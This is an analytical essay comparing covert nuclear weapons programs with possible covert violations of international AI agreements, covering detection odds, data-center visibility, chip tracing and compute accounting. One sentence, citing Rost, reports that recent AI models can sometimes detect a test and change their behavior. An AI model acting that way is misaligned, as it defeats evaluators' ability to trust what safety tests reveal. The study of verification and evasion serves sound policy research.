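Iraq suffered the most for its secret nuclear work, and continued to suffer after the program had ended. The UN imposed sanctions over the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but the Security Council later made disarmament a condition for ending the oil embargo, so Iraq's false declarations helped prolong it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also records American missile strikes in January 1993, meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and American and British bombing in December 1998. By 2003 Iraq no longer had a nuclear program, but the American and British governments did not believe its denials.

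The political scientist Vipin Narang said in 2022 that leaders who hide a program often expect to "lose the program but not the regime". He cited Bashar al-Assad, then still in power, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Rebels have since overthrown Assad, for reasons that had little to do with his reactor. Iran is a clearer counterexample. According to the Stimson Center, President Donald Trump's stated aims for the war of February 2026 included preventing an Iranian bomb and overthrowing the government or at least removing its leaders. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader.

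### How states that hide have fared

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argued that the way a state pursues the bomb affects its chances of getting one. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, covers every known attempt. At least 29 states made some nuclear effort, 19 of them sought a bomb, and 10 succeeded. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of the book, counts 10 states that tried in secret. Together with the states MIT names under the other strategies, this gives:

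| Strategy | Sought the bomb | Got it |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting: too strong for others to stop | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit: a great power tolerates the program | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding: neither advantage | 10 | 1 |

South Africa was the state that succeeded in building nuclear weapons secretly, and it was outside the NPT when it did so. Still, according to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union asked the United States in the 1970s to help attack one of South Africa's main nuclear plants, but the United States did not respond positively.

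Narang puts North Korea in the sheltered group, with China as its protector, so he does not count the one success among the six as a case of hiding. As far as anyone knows, no NPT party has kept a program secret until it had a bomb.

The contrast between these strategies is partly built into their definitions. A sprinter is a state that others could not stop, so sprinters' success is unsurprising. If China had forced North Korea to give up in 1994, North Korea would probably now count as a failed hider. MIT reports that Narang's model correctly predicts over 85% of historical cases, but he developed it by studying those cases. Switzer calls it a rule of thumb rather than a testable model. He objects that it treats a signed alliance as decisive, when the deciding factor is whether a state believes its ally will keep the promise.

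Six cases are also too few to establish a success rate. Even if they were a random sample of would-be cheaters, one success in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%, at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, because it excludes undiscovered programs. It probably misses few finished bombs, since a state that wants a bomb to deter its enemies has to let them know about it.

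### Why did five of the six fail?

Discovery alone did not determine whether a secret program succeeded. Iraq's enrichment program was still secret when the war over Kuwait stopped it. Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, but it still acquired nuclear weapons. Discovery mattered most when another state was ready to act on it, as Israel was in Syria and the United States was in Taiwan.

The fear of discovery may have done more to slow these programs. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), Narang says that hiding a program forces "inefficiencies into the process" and gives others time to find it. Iraq buried power lines and machined its own magnets from crude castings. Libya took its centrifuges apart and moved them before it had put any uranium in them. Inspections and satellites can therefore slow a program that nobody has detected.

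Bad management is the main rival explanation. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* describes how the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared Iraq and Libya using archives, fieldwork and interviews with scientists and officials from both countries. VCDNP, which hosted her in 2017, reports that she concluded neither leader made the bomb his top priority. Both had also weakened the state institutions needed for such a project. Libya could not find enough qualified people, and most of its initiatives stalled almost at once, yet its officials believed they were only five years from a bomb.

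This explains Libya well. It explains Iraq's delays better than its failure, because Braut-Hegghammer also thinks Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. Her findings don't mean dictators are bound to fail. North Korea was poorer than Iraq and just as much under one man's control, but it kept its program going for decades and depended less on foreign experts.

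Export controls made it harder, but not impossible, to build a bomb in secret. Iraq could not buy a replacement reactor or low-enriched uranium. But the controls did not cover the main equipment for its electromagnetic separators, and German experts sold Iraq centrifuge designs despite the rules. The Khan network supplied Libya through countries that barely checked exports.

Pressure from an ally worked best in Taiwan, which needed American protection more than a bomb. Sanctions have a more mixed record. They gave Gaddafi a reason to negotiate and probably helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal. But Iran kept enriching uranium through four rounds of UN sanctions, and North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on it. These cases may understate the effect of sanctions, because they leave out any country dependent on foreign trade that never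 started a program for fear of losing that trade.

It was also partly Iran's choice not to build a bomb. It apparently stopped its organized weapons work in 2003, then spent two decades getting closer to a bomb without building one. In *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Shaw (2022) draws two recommendations from Narang's book, which are to delay a program to gain time for political change and to weaken domestic agreement on building a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal did some of both while it lasted.

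### Do air strikes work?

Fuhrmann, writing before the 2025 strikes on Iran, counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during ongoing wars. Every target was undemocratic, and attackers usually had a history of violent conflict with the target. He argued that a strike is more likely to succeed when a program depends on a single plant, as in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. He warned that Iran had at least six important sites. The strikes of June 2025 hit seven facilities, and inspectors still cannot say where all the enriched uranium is.

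The raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most disputed case. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from Iraqi sources that the raid set off a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder route. A Belfer Center policy brief adds that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons. Carpenter and Grufman quote Braut-Hegghammer's view that the raid's most important effect was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

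Iraqi scientists were already assessing enrichment methods before the raid, so her claim that no program existed is true only if "program" means an organized effort with money and political backing.

Syria did not respond to the raid on its reactor as Iraq had, and nobody has found evidence that it tried to build a second one. This is probably because Syria could do less on its own. It had relied on North Korea, while Iraq had oil money and thousands of engineers. Iran is more like Iraq. In *The War in Iran and Implications for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Panda, Gerami and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda predicts that the war will not eliminate Iran's capacity to seek a bomb and may make its leaders want one more. The Soufan Center's *Unraveling the Regime?* (2025) made much the same prediction after the first strikes. However, neither American intelligence nor the IAEA has reported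 that Iran has begun building a weapon.

### What shielded North Korea

North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul, so any attack on Yongbyon risked a war that could devastate the city within hours. Fuhrmann notes that South Korea had considered a raid as early as 1991. William Perry, the American defense secretary during the 1994 crisis, later said that Washington was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program, but Washington ultimately judged the likely harm too great.

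China's protection mattered at least as much. Narang told MIT that North Korea could not have built the bomb without it. In Switzer's summary of Narang's argument, China could have stopped North Korea but tolerated a nuclear neighbor that kept the United States and South Korea at bay. North Korea's economy was also very isolated. Governments other than China had little trade to cut off, so sanctions could hurt only as much as China allowed.

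North Korea had all of this before it had a bomb, so its safety since 2006 may owe less to nuclear weapons than it seems. Other countries can't easily copy these advantages. Iran's nearest equivalent was its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz. Fuhrmann listed this among the risks that American officials had to consider, but the United States attacked anyway. Global Security Review's *The Iran War and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes a framework agreement that June promising relief for shipping through the strait, but the two sides were deadlocked again by November.

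### Should a ruler finish the bomb?

Many writers draw a simple lesson from Libya and Iran, that a state is safer if it builds the bomb. Gaddafi gave up his program, and rebels killed him eight years later after NATO had bombed his forces. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Iran War Has Broken Nuclear Deterrence Theory* contrasts Iran, which was bombed after it signed a deal and shipped out its uranium, with North Korea, which built nuclear weapons and was not bombed. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran's nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026) calls a nuclear deterrent the ultimate form of self-help.

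Gaddafi never had that choice. In 2003 he had nine connected centrifuges and no bulk supply of rotors, and the network that supplied him was about to collapse. If he had kept the parts, he would still have had no bomb, and he would have faced continued American sanctions and perhaps an attack. The comparison between Iran and North Korea also leaves out what Iran did after the deal broke down. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

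The cases support the narrower lesson that a ruler who disarms cannot count on lasting goodwill. Western governments welcomed Gaddafi back and later helped bring him down. The United States left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it. In *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, Perkovich (2026) writes that the damage to the treaty system began with that decision. A ruler could reasonably conclude that a promise of sanctions relief may not outlast the next American election.

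But "finish the bomb" leaves out the years between starting a program and finishing it, when five of the six states ran into serious trouble. Shaw quotes Narang as saying that hiders expect "a violent fate if discovered". Shaw also says a generation of research has found that nothing stops a determined state, but 9 of the 19 states that sought a bomb did not get one. The claim holds only if every state that failed is assumed to have lacked determination.

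Roughly nine in ten of the United Nations' 193 members never sought a bomb, and most of them have not suffered for it. This is a common reply, but it is weak evidence about a ruler in Gaddafi's position, since many of those countries have no powerful enemy or have an ally with nuclear weapons. As Shaw points out, Narang studied only states that had considered the bomb, so his theory cannot explain why the others never sought one.

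Japan and South Korea are among the states to watch because they face a serious threat and have the technical means to build a bomb. According to Narang, Japanese leaders hint at going nuclear whenever their security worsens, and Washington responds each time by renewing its promise of protection. If that promise loses credibility, Japan's restraint may weaken. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) expects most countries to keep their options open and buy more missiles and drones rather than seek a bomb. CSIS's *Iran and the Changing Character of the Nonproliferation Regime* predicts that the risk of proliferation will rise. Both could be right, because having more countries within months of a bomb would increase the danger even if none built one.

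### Does detection deter when the Security Council is divided?

Gilinsky cites an IAEA fact sheet which says that stopping proliferation depends on knowing about nuclear activities, having access to them, and the will of other governments to act. He considers the will to act the hardest to assure. Put as simple arithmetic:

*chance of punishment = chance of detection × chance that somebody acts on it*

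Suppose inspectors would catch 80% of violations and governments would punish a quarter of those they learned about. A state that cheated would then face a 20% chance of punishment. Perfect detection would raise that chance only to 25%, while punishing half of the detected violations would raise it to 40%.

The Security Council has usually acted slowly or not at all. Iran's secret sites became public in August 2002, but the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Peh and Park attribute the delay to obstruction and politics rather than any failure of detection. The Council did not punish North Korea in 1993 or Syria in 2011. In November 2026, two months after the Board had reported Iran to the Council, the United States and its European partners returned to the Board and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

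Peh and Park describe a circular problem. Governments are more willing to punish violations when few states cheat, because enforcement is then less burdensome, but few states will refrain from cheating unless they expect punishment. Detection can help break this circle by showing governments which states to act against, but a permanent member of the UN Security Council can still veto action there.

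Individual governments have sometimes acted without the UN Security Council, so a state caught cheating still faces a risk. But that risk depends on who its enemies are. Israel left Algeria's nuclear program alone, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. President George W. Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007, and Israel bombed it instead.

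States have also bombed lawful nuclear facilities. Osirak was under IAEA safeguards when Israel destroyed it. Iraq, during its war with Iran in the 1980s, repeatedly bombed the unfinished power plant at Bushehr, a civilian project begun with West German help. If declared reactors can also be attacked, a ruler with dangerous enemies has less reason to follow the rules.

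## What would give away a covert AI program, compared with a nuclear one?

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, and a state might try to break one in secret, as Iraq did with the NPT. A large AI data center would be easier to spot than a centrifuge plant, because it uses far more electricity and has to shed the heat, but a small data center looks like an ordinary commercial building. Even if inspectors got inside, they would find no equivalent of uranium dust from which to work out what the machines had been doing.

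Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips, which gradually adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. This can take months. Specialists call both the chips and their calculations "compute", and often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common type) that would do the same work.

### Uranium and chips

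The National Academies estimate that a program making ten significant quantities a year would need 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium annually. Satellites can easily pick out uranium mines and mills. But many countries have the ore, and a state can also import uranium or extract it from phosphates, as Iraq did.

AI chips come from far fewer places than centrifuge parts, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A. Q. Khan's network, by contrast, had centrifuge parts made in an ordinary Malaysian workshop.

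China is a partial exception because Huawei makes its own AI chips, though a shortage of fast memory limits how many it can make. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But Epoch also expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so controls on foreign suppliers may not constrain China for long.

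### Heat, gas and dust

A reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect this. The reactor at Yongbyon produced a tenth as much heat, but American satellites still confirmed that it was running in 1986 by detecting steam above its cooling tower. Heat gives away a reactor only after it starts, so it could not have revealed Syria's, which Israel destroyed before then.

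Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and stays there until workers cut up and dissolve the fuel. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters let it through. The National Academies cite a 1999 study by an IAEA expert group, which estimated that instruments could detect the krypton from a small plant more than 100 km downwind in stable weather. A network of 26 stations would very likely detect such a plant in the parts of the Middle East most able to support one. Civilian plants also release krypton, which can complicate the search.

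Centrifuge plants release very little. The uranium gas inside the machines is at low pressure, so a small leak tends to draw air in. The 1999 study estimated that a plant producing 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would lose between 0.01 and 1 gram of it to the air. Escaped gas soon turns into compounds that occur in nature, so only particles with an altered share of U-235 would reveal enrichment. Even at the higher leak rate, 26 stations would cover only a tiny fraction of the same region, so inspectors still depend on swipe samples from a suspected building.

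Iraq's electromagnetic separators were far more conspicuous than centrifuges because they needed huge magnets and a lot of electricity, and such plants normally release much more uranium. The National Academies thought a state would now choose this method only if it could not get centrifuges. Yet analysts did not realize until 1991 that Tarmiya was an electromagnetic separation plant, because they did not expect anyone to use such an old method.

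### What a satellite sees at a data center

A data center releases nothing radioactive, but it turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

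An H100 can draw about 700 watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a whole facility draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives:

*100,000 chips × 0.7 kW × 2 = 140 MW*

Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, or 100 MW for 100,000 chips. The newest chips do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's count, the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and 1,246 MW of power for its computing equipment, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts each. A state that has to rely on weaker chips therefore needs a larger and more visible site to do the same work.

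Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The building for that many chips would cover only about 2,000 square meters, so its cooling towers would look too big for it. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's. The table compares the sites by power:

| Site | Power | What shows from outside |
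|---|---|---|
| Reactor making ten significant quantities a year | 250 MW of heat | Heat visible to infrared satellites |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 100 MW | Large cooling plant, generators, substation |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers out of proportion to the building |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| Centrifuge plant making ten significant quantities a year | About 0.3 MW | A commercial or industrial building of 10,000 square meters |
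| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

A centrifuge plant that could supply ten bombs a year would thus use less power than 1,000 AI chips.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single test. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to find data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure could also be too low. Epoch notes that a standard Amazon data center can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

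A search of a whole country would also turn up false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, most of which would not have been used to train advanced AI. Electricity records would also produce false leads, because smelters and cryptocurrency miners draw power around the clock too. The US government had identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States.

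Investigators may also have less time to notice construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Tarmiya was still far from complete more than three years after Iraq hired a construction firm.

### How much of the world's compute has anyone found?

Investigators can trace most AI chips to an owner. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million traceable chips out of 20.2 million, or 78%. These figures may be in H100-equivalents, Epoch's usual unit, rather than physical chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

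Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to smaller firms and unknown owners. Its Chinese estimates exclude smuggled chips, which are among those an inspector would most want to find.

An inspector can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI had located sites with an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 78%). Its database covered 99 sites by the end of that month. Koopmanschap and Barten give an older figure of 15%, which Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* based on 13 American sites.

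The rest is not necessarily hidden. Epoch is a small group that works mainly from public sources and concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It says it may miss many data centers under 100 MW. But most of the sites in its database are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Its analysts often start from a news report and then look for the building. A government running a covert program would not give them that lead, so Epoch's 45% is a poor guide to the chance of finding such a program.

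Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing could reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about a million, which would limit the size of any hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring. If these are H100-equivalents, a million would make a cluster two-thirds the size of Colossus 2.

### Who would know?

South Africa's secret weapons program employed about 1,000 people in all and no more than 300 at a time, not counting thousands more in uranium mining and enrichment. The National Academies estimate that even an experienced state would need several hundred people for a completely secret program. Managers could mislead staff about the purpose of the work, but this would be hard if everyone knew the state had to declare all its nuclear activities.

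An AI program needs builders, electricians and chip suppliers as well as specialists who can design and run a large training effort. But the people who install and cool the chips do not need to know what they are calculating, and the same hardware can train a banned model or run a shopping website's recommendations. Fewer people could therefore recognize a violation, and a smaller site would need fewer staff of every kind.

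The methods that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely heavily on people. Three of the six main methods are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The paper treats satellite images as only a supplement. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Only two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work.

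### What fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks, each with a nuclear counterpart. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored data centers do no forbidden work, as the IAEA does at declared plants. Governments have to keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, much as they use export controls to try to keep centrifuge parts out of covert nuclear programs. Someone also has to find chips that are already hidden, just as hidden nuclear sites such as Natanz had to be found.

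They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity would be the first task to fail. The other two tasks involve chips that are known from the factory onward, so a smaller violation does not make each chip much harder to follow. But a smaller hidden site has fewer distinguishing features and resembles more innocent buildings. Even without deliberate concealment, detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think this would be difficult at the upper end.

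How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight sets of proposals would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations: 10²⁴ in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that Epoch says most frontier training uses. If the chips achieve 40% of that in practice, they would reach each limit after:

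| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

A state using a cluster small enough to escape satellites would need at least four years to break the loosest proposed limit. It could break the strictest in five months with chips that fit in a container. The proposal with the strictest limit therefore calls for monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

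The ranking of the three tasks depends partly on Koopmanschap and Barten's assumptions that governments have carried out the other two and that officials could, as a last resort, shut down a monitored site or halt chip production. They do not consider political resistance or how the United States and China would check each other. But the nuclear record supports their main point, since inspectors were not routinely visiting Tarmiya, Natanz or the Syrian reactor.

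If governments controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when a state joined the agreement. They would still face the problem the IAEA had in North Korea, where the dispute was about what the state already had when inspections began.

### No dust and no fixed quantity

In 2019 and 2020 inspectors in Iran found uranium particles from a program that had ended in the early 2000s. AI training leaves no isotopic trace. A chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions, and the operator can delete the records.

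Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a substitute that resembles the IAEA's bookkeeping. The operator would list everything its chips had done, and inspectors would repeat some of the listed work in a data center that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that its chips had too few unexplained hours left for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 3.5 million:

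*3.5 million ÷ 88 million ≈ 4%*

Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96% of the site's time, or more than 99.6% at a site ten times larger. The IAEA has the same difficulty with the plutonium accounts at Rokkasho. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart describe still needed years of development when they wrote, and the bookkeeping covers only known chips.

A model can also be copied without removing the original, whereas taking uranium from a store leaves less behind, which the accounts may show. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. A state that stole one could skip training, the most conspicuous part of the work, though it would still need chips to run the copy. Libya could give up its centrifuges by loading them onto a plane, but handing over a model would not prove that a government had kept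 no copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore want developers to start early on protecting models from theft.

The last difference is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that let developers get the same ability from less compute. Enrichment plants became much smaller when engineers replaced magnets with centrifuges, but the separative work needed for a given amount of weapons-grade uranium has not fallen. If the compute needed for a training job fell by two-thirds each year, a job that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, by which time satellites would probably miss the site.

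These hidden sites would be small next to today's largest clusters. By the same arithmetic as in the table, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about ten days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 1% of its capacity, and Epoch found in June 2026 that the record capacity for a single site had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a small covert program would fall further behind, which would make it less of a threat if the main danger comes from whoever has the most capable model. But if any model above a certain level of capability is dangerous, a covert program could still be a threat however large other clusters become. An agreement that stopped the largest projects would also give a hidden one the chance to catch up.

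### Can inspectors measure what matters?

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) doubts that the IAEA is a good model for AI. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they do not need to be as capable as the thing they are inspecting. AI capability has no such physical measure. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but if the model fails the test, that does not prove it can't. Recent models can also sometimes detect a test and change their behavior.

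The usual reply is that an agreement can limit compute instead. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk and would check it mainly by tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. They argue that chips come from a narrow supply chain, that covert sites may be hard to detect, and that a state could spread one training run over many small sites, none of which would look important by itself.

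Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way. The IAEA measures a country's nuclear material, not its scientists' ability to design a bomb, because even the best design is useless without enough material. Rost's objection therefore applies to agreements that would rest on testing models, and much less to those that would count chips and operations.

But compute is a less reliable indicator of danger than uranium. The amount of fissile material a bomb needs varies with the design, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows the minimum compute a dangerous model needs, and the amount keeps falling. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further or letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a limit on the original training run would miss both. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors might confirm that a model stayed under a limit without showing that the limit addressed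 the danger. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and each reduction would require inspectors to look for smaller hidden sites.

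## What does the nuclear record imply about the odds of cheating on an AI agreement?

A state can get away with breaking an agreement in two ways. It can reach its goal before anyone notices, or others can notice and fail to stop it:

*chance of success = chance of finishing unseen + chance that others notice first × chance that they fail to stop it*

None of the six NPT parties that worked secretly toward a bomb built one before being detected. Only North Korea succeeded, testing a bomb after it was detected and announced its withdrawal from the treaty. One success in six is a thin basis for judging what would happen under an AI agreement, but there is no direct evidence because governments have not yet made one.

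### What can six cases settle?

One common way to handle a small count is to treat every possible success rate as equally likely at first and then adjust for the evidence. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. It gives an estimate of:

*(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2) = (1 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 25%*

The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 58%, so the six cases cannot tell a long shot from an even bet.

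Other ways of counting don't help much. Baker uses a list of seven NPT parties that sought the bomb, which adds South Korea and Yugoslavia and leaves out Taiwan. Narang's ten "hiders" leave out North Korea but include South Africa, which succeeded.

| Count | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six states: got the bomb | 1 of 6 | 25% | 4–58% |
| The six states: got it before anyone noticed | 0 of 6 | 12.5% | Under 1% to 41% |
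| Baker's seven: got the bomb | 1 of 7 | 22% | 3–53% |
| Narang's hiders: got the bomb | 1 of 10 | 17% | 2–41% |

The estimates are similar partly because they reuse many of the same cases. The intervals also account only for chance, not for the possibility that AI differs from uranium in ways that matter.

### Ten years or one?

The biggest difference may be speed. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of detecting a secret program in any given year. This figure is only an illustration. A program that needs ten years and one that needs a single year would then stay hidden with these chances:

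*0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, but 0.8¹ = 80%*

The next table shows results for other detection rates. At 7% a year, about half of all programs would go undetected for at least ten years, which is roughly the median for the nuclear programs that were discovered.

| Yearly chance of detection | Hidden for 10 years | Hidden for 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 48% | 93% |
| 20% | 11% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

Inspectors would need an 89% chance of finding a one-year program within the year, or about 17% each month, to make it as risky as a ten-year program with a 20% chance of detection each year.

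Suppose, again only for illustration, that governments stop 80% of the programs they detect. At a 20% yearly chance of detection, the ten-year program succeeds 29% of the time and the one-year program 84%. If governments also need six months to act, a warning in the last six months comes too late. The ten-year program's chance of success then rises only to 30%, but the one-year program's rises to 92%.

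One year is a reasonable estimate for a state that already has the chips. A state that first has to build a large data center might need three years, and with a 20% chance of detection each year, it would stay hidden that long about half the time.

The constant detection rate is the weakest assumption. A building site attracts attention, while Syria's stored fuel lay in a walled-up room for almost 19 years. Repeated looks at the same building also aren't independent, because an analyst who mistakes a data center for a hospital in March will probably do so again in April. If some sites are much better hidden than others, long programs survive more often than the formula suggests.

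### Who would be cheating?

The six nuclear cases were small or middling powers. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a serious violation is most likely there. The NPT never had to disarm either country. Both have a Security Council veto and a nuclear arsenal, so other states would be less willing to bomb their data centers than Israel was to bomb Syria's reactor. In Narang's tally, all six states that were too strong for others to stop got the bomb. The strength of the United States and China therefore raises the odds of successful cheating, probably by a lot.

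The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Baker looked at the three that had extensive inspections and found just one accusation of a serious secret violation. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a ground-launched intermediate-range missile, 26 years after the 1987 treaty banning them took effect, and later withdrew from the treaty. If the accusation was right, the United States detected the violation but the treaty still collapsed. Even so, one accusation across three treaties is a decent record, and it suggests that great powers often comply when each can watch the other and respond in kind.

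More capable states could mean more attempts to cheat, though the odds of any single attempt would stay the same. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 58% with three attempts and 76% with five. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more actors to become capable of a violation as the compute it requires falls.

Ease of detection could raise or lower the odds of cheating, because large data centers are easier to see than centrifuge plants, but small ones may be invisible. The 10 MW cutoff between large and small rests on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier*, a program he posted on GitHub in 2025. The program missed all four of the smaller sites in its sample, but with a uniform prior, a result from so few sites is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 52%.

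The odds of cheating also depend on how other countries could respond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that depends on imported chips would therefore be easier to cut off than Libya was, and it would fall behind as others bought newer chips. That lowers the odds of cheating for most states. A cutoff would do much less against the United States or against China, which makes some of its own chips, and it could not recall a model that someone has already trained and copied.

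If a great power cheats, the obvious response is to resume one's own training. This requires no Security Council vote, but it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how to respond, because their analysis ends when somebody detects the violation.

### What AI proposals say about the IAEA

Belfield wants an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, which would check how governments regulate their AI companies. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT, would let only countries with approved rules import the most advanced chips. His description of the nuclear system as one "in which misuse is prevented" is too generous, as Iraq, Iran and North Korea show. It is more defensible to say that few NPT parties have tried to build a bomb and only one has succeeded.

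*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also uses the NPT and the IAEA as a model for its "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls to prevent training runs above a limit. The controls would track chips from the factory, license their use and build limits into the hardware. But according to a later comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposal includes none of eight listed methods for finding hidden chips, such as satellites, whistleblowers or interviews. That is close to how the IAEA worked before 1991. Tracking from the factory would narrow the gap for new chips, but not for those already sold.

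In Iran, IAEA samples proved the secret enrichment, but only after others had exposed Natanz, so the case doesn't show that inspectors can find a hidden program by themselves. An AI agency that copied only the inspectors would lack the outside sources that exposed the site.

Allison and Herzog call monitoring during the late Cold War and into the 1990s "relatively robust at detecting violations", but add that it largely missed Iraq. It also missed the South Korean and Romanian plutonium experiments at the time. Its main success in that period was detecting North Korea's false declaration.

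Their own model concerns nuclear weapons, and in particular whether AI will make secret bomb programs easier to hide. It is a subtraction:

*relative advantage = evasion capability − detection capability*

Allison and Herzog subtract a detection score from an evasion score, and if the result is positive, hiding tends to work. They start evasion at 20 and detection at 50, which gives −30. Evasion then grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and slower later, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. Detection improves in steps, usually after a crisis, as it did after the discovery of Iraq's covert nuclear program.

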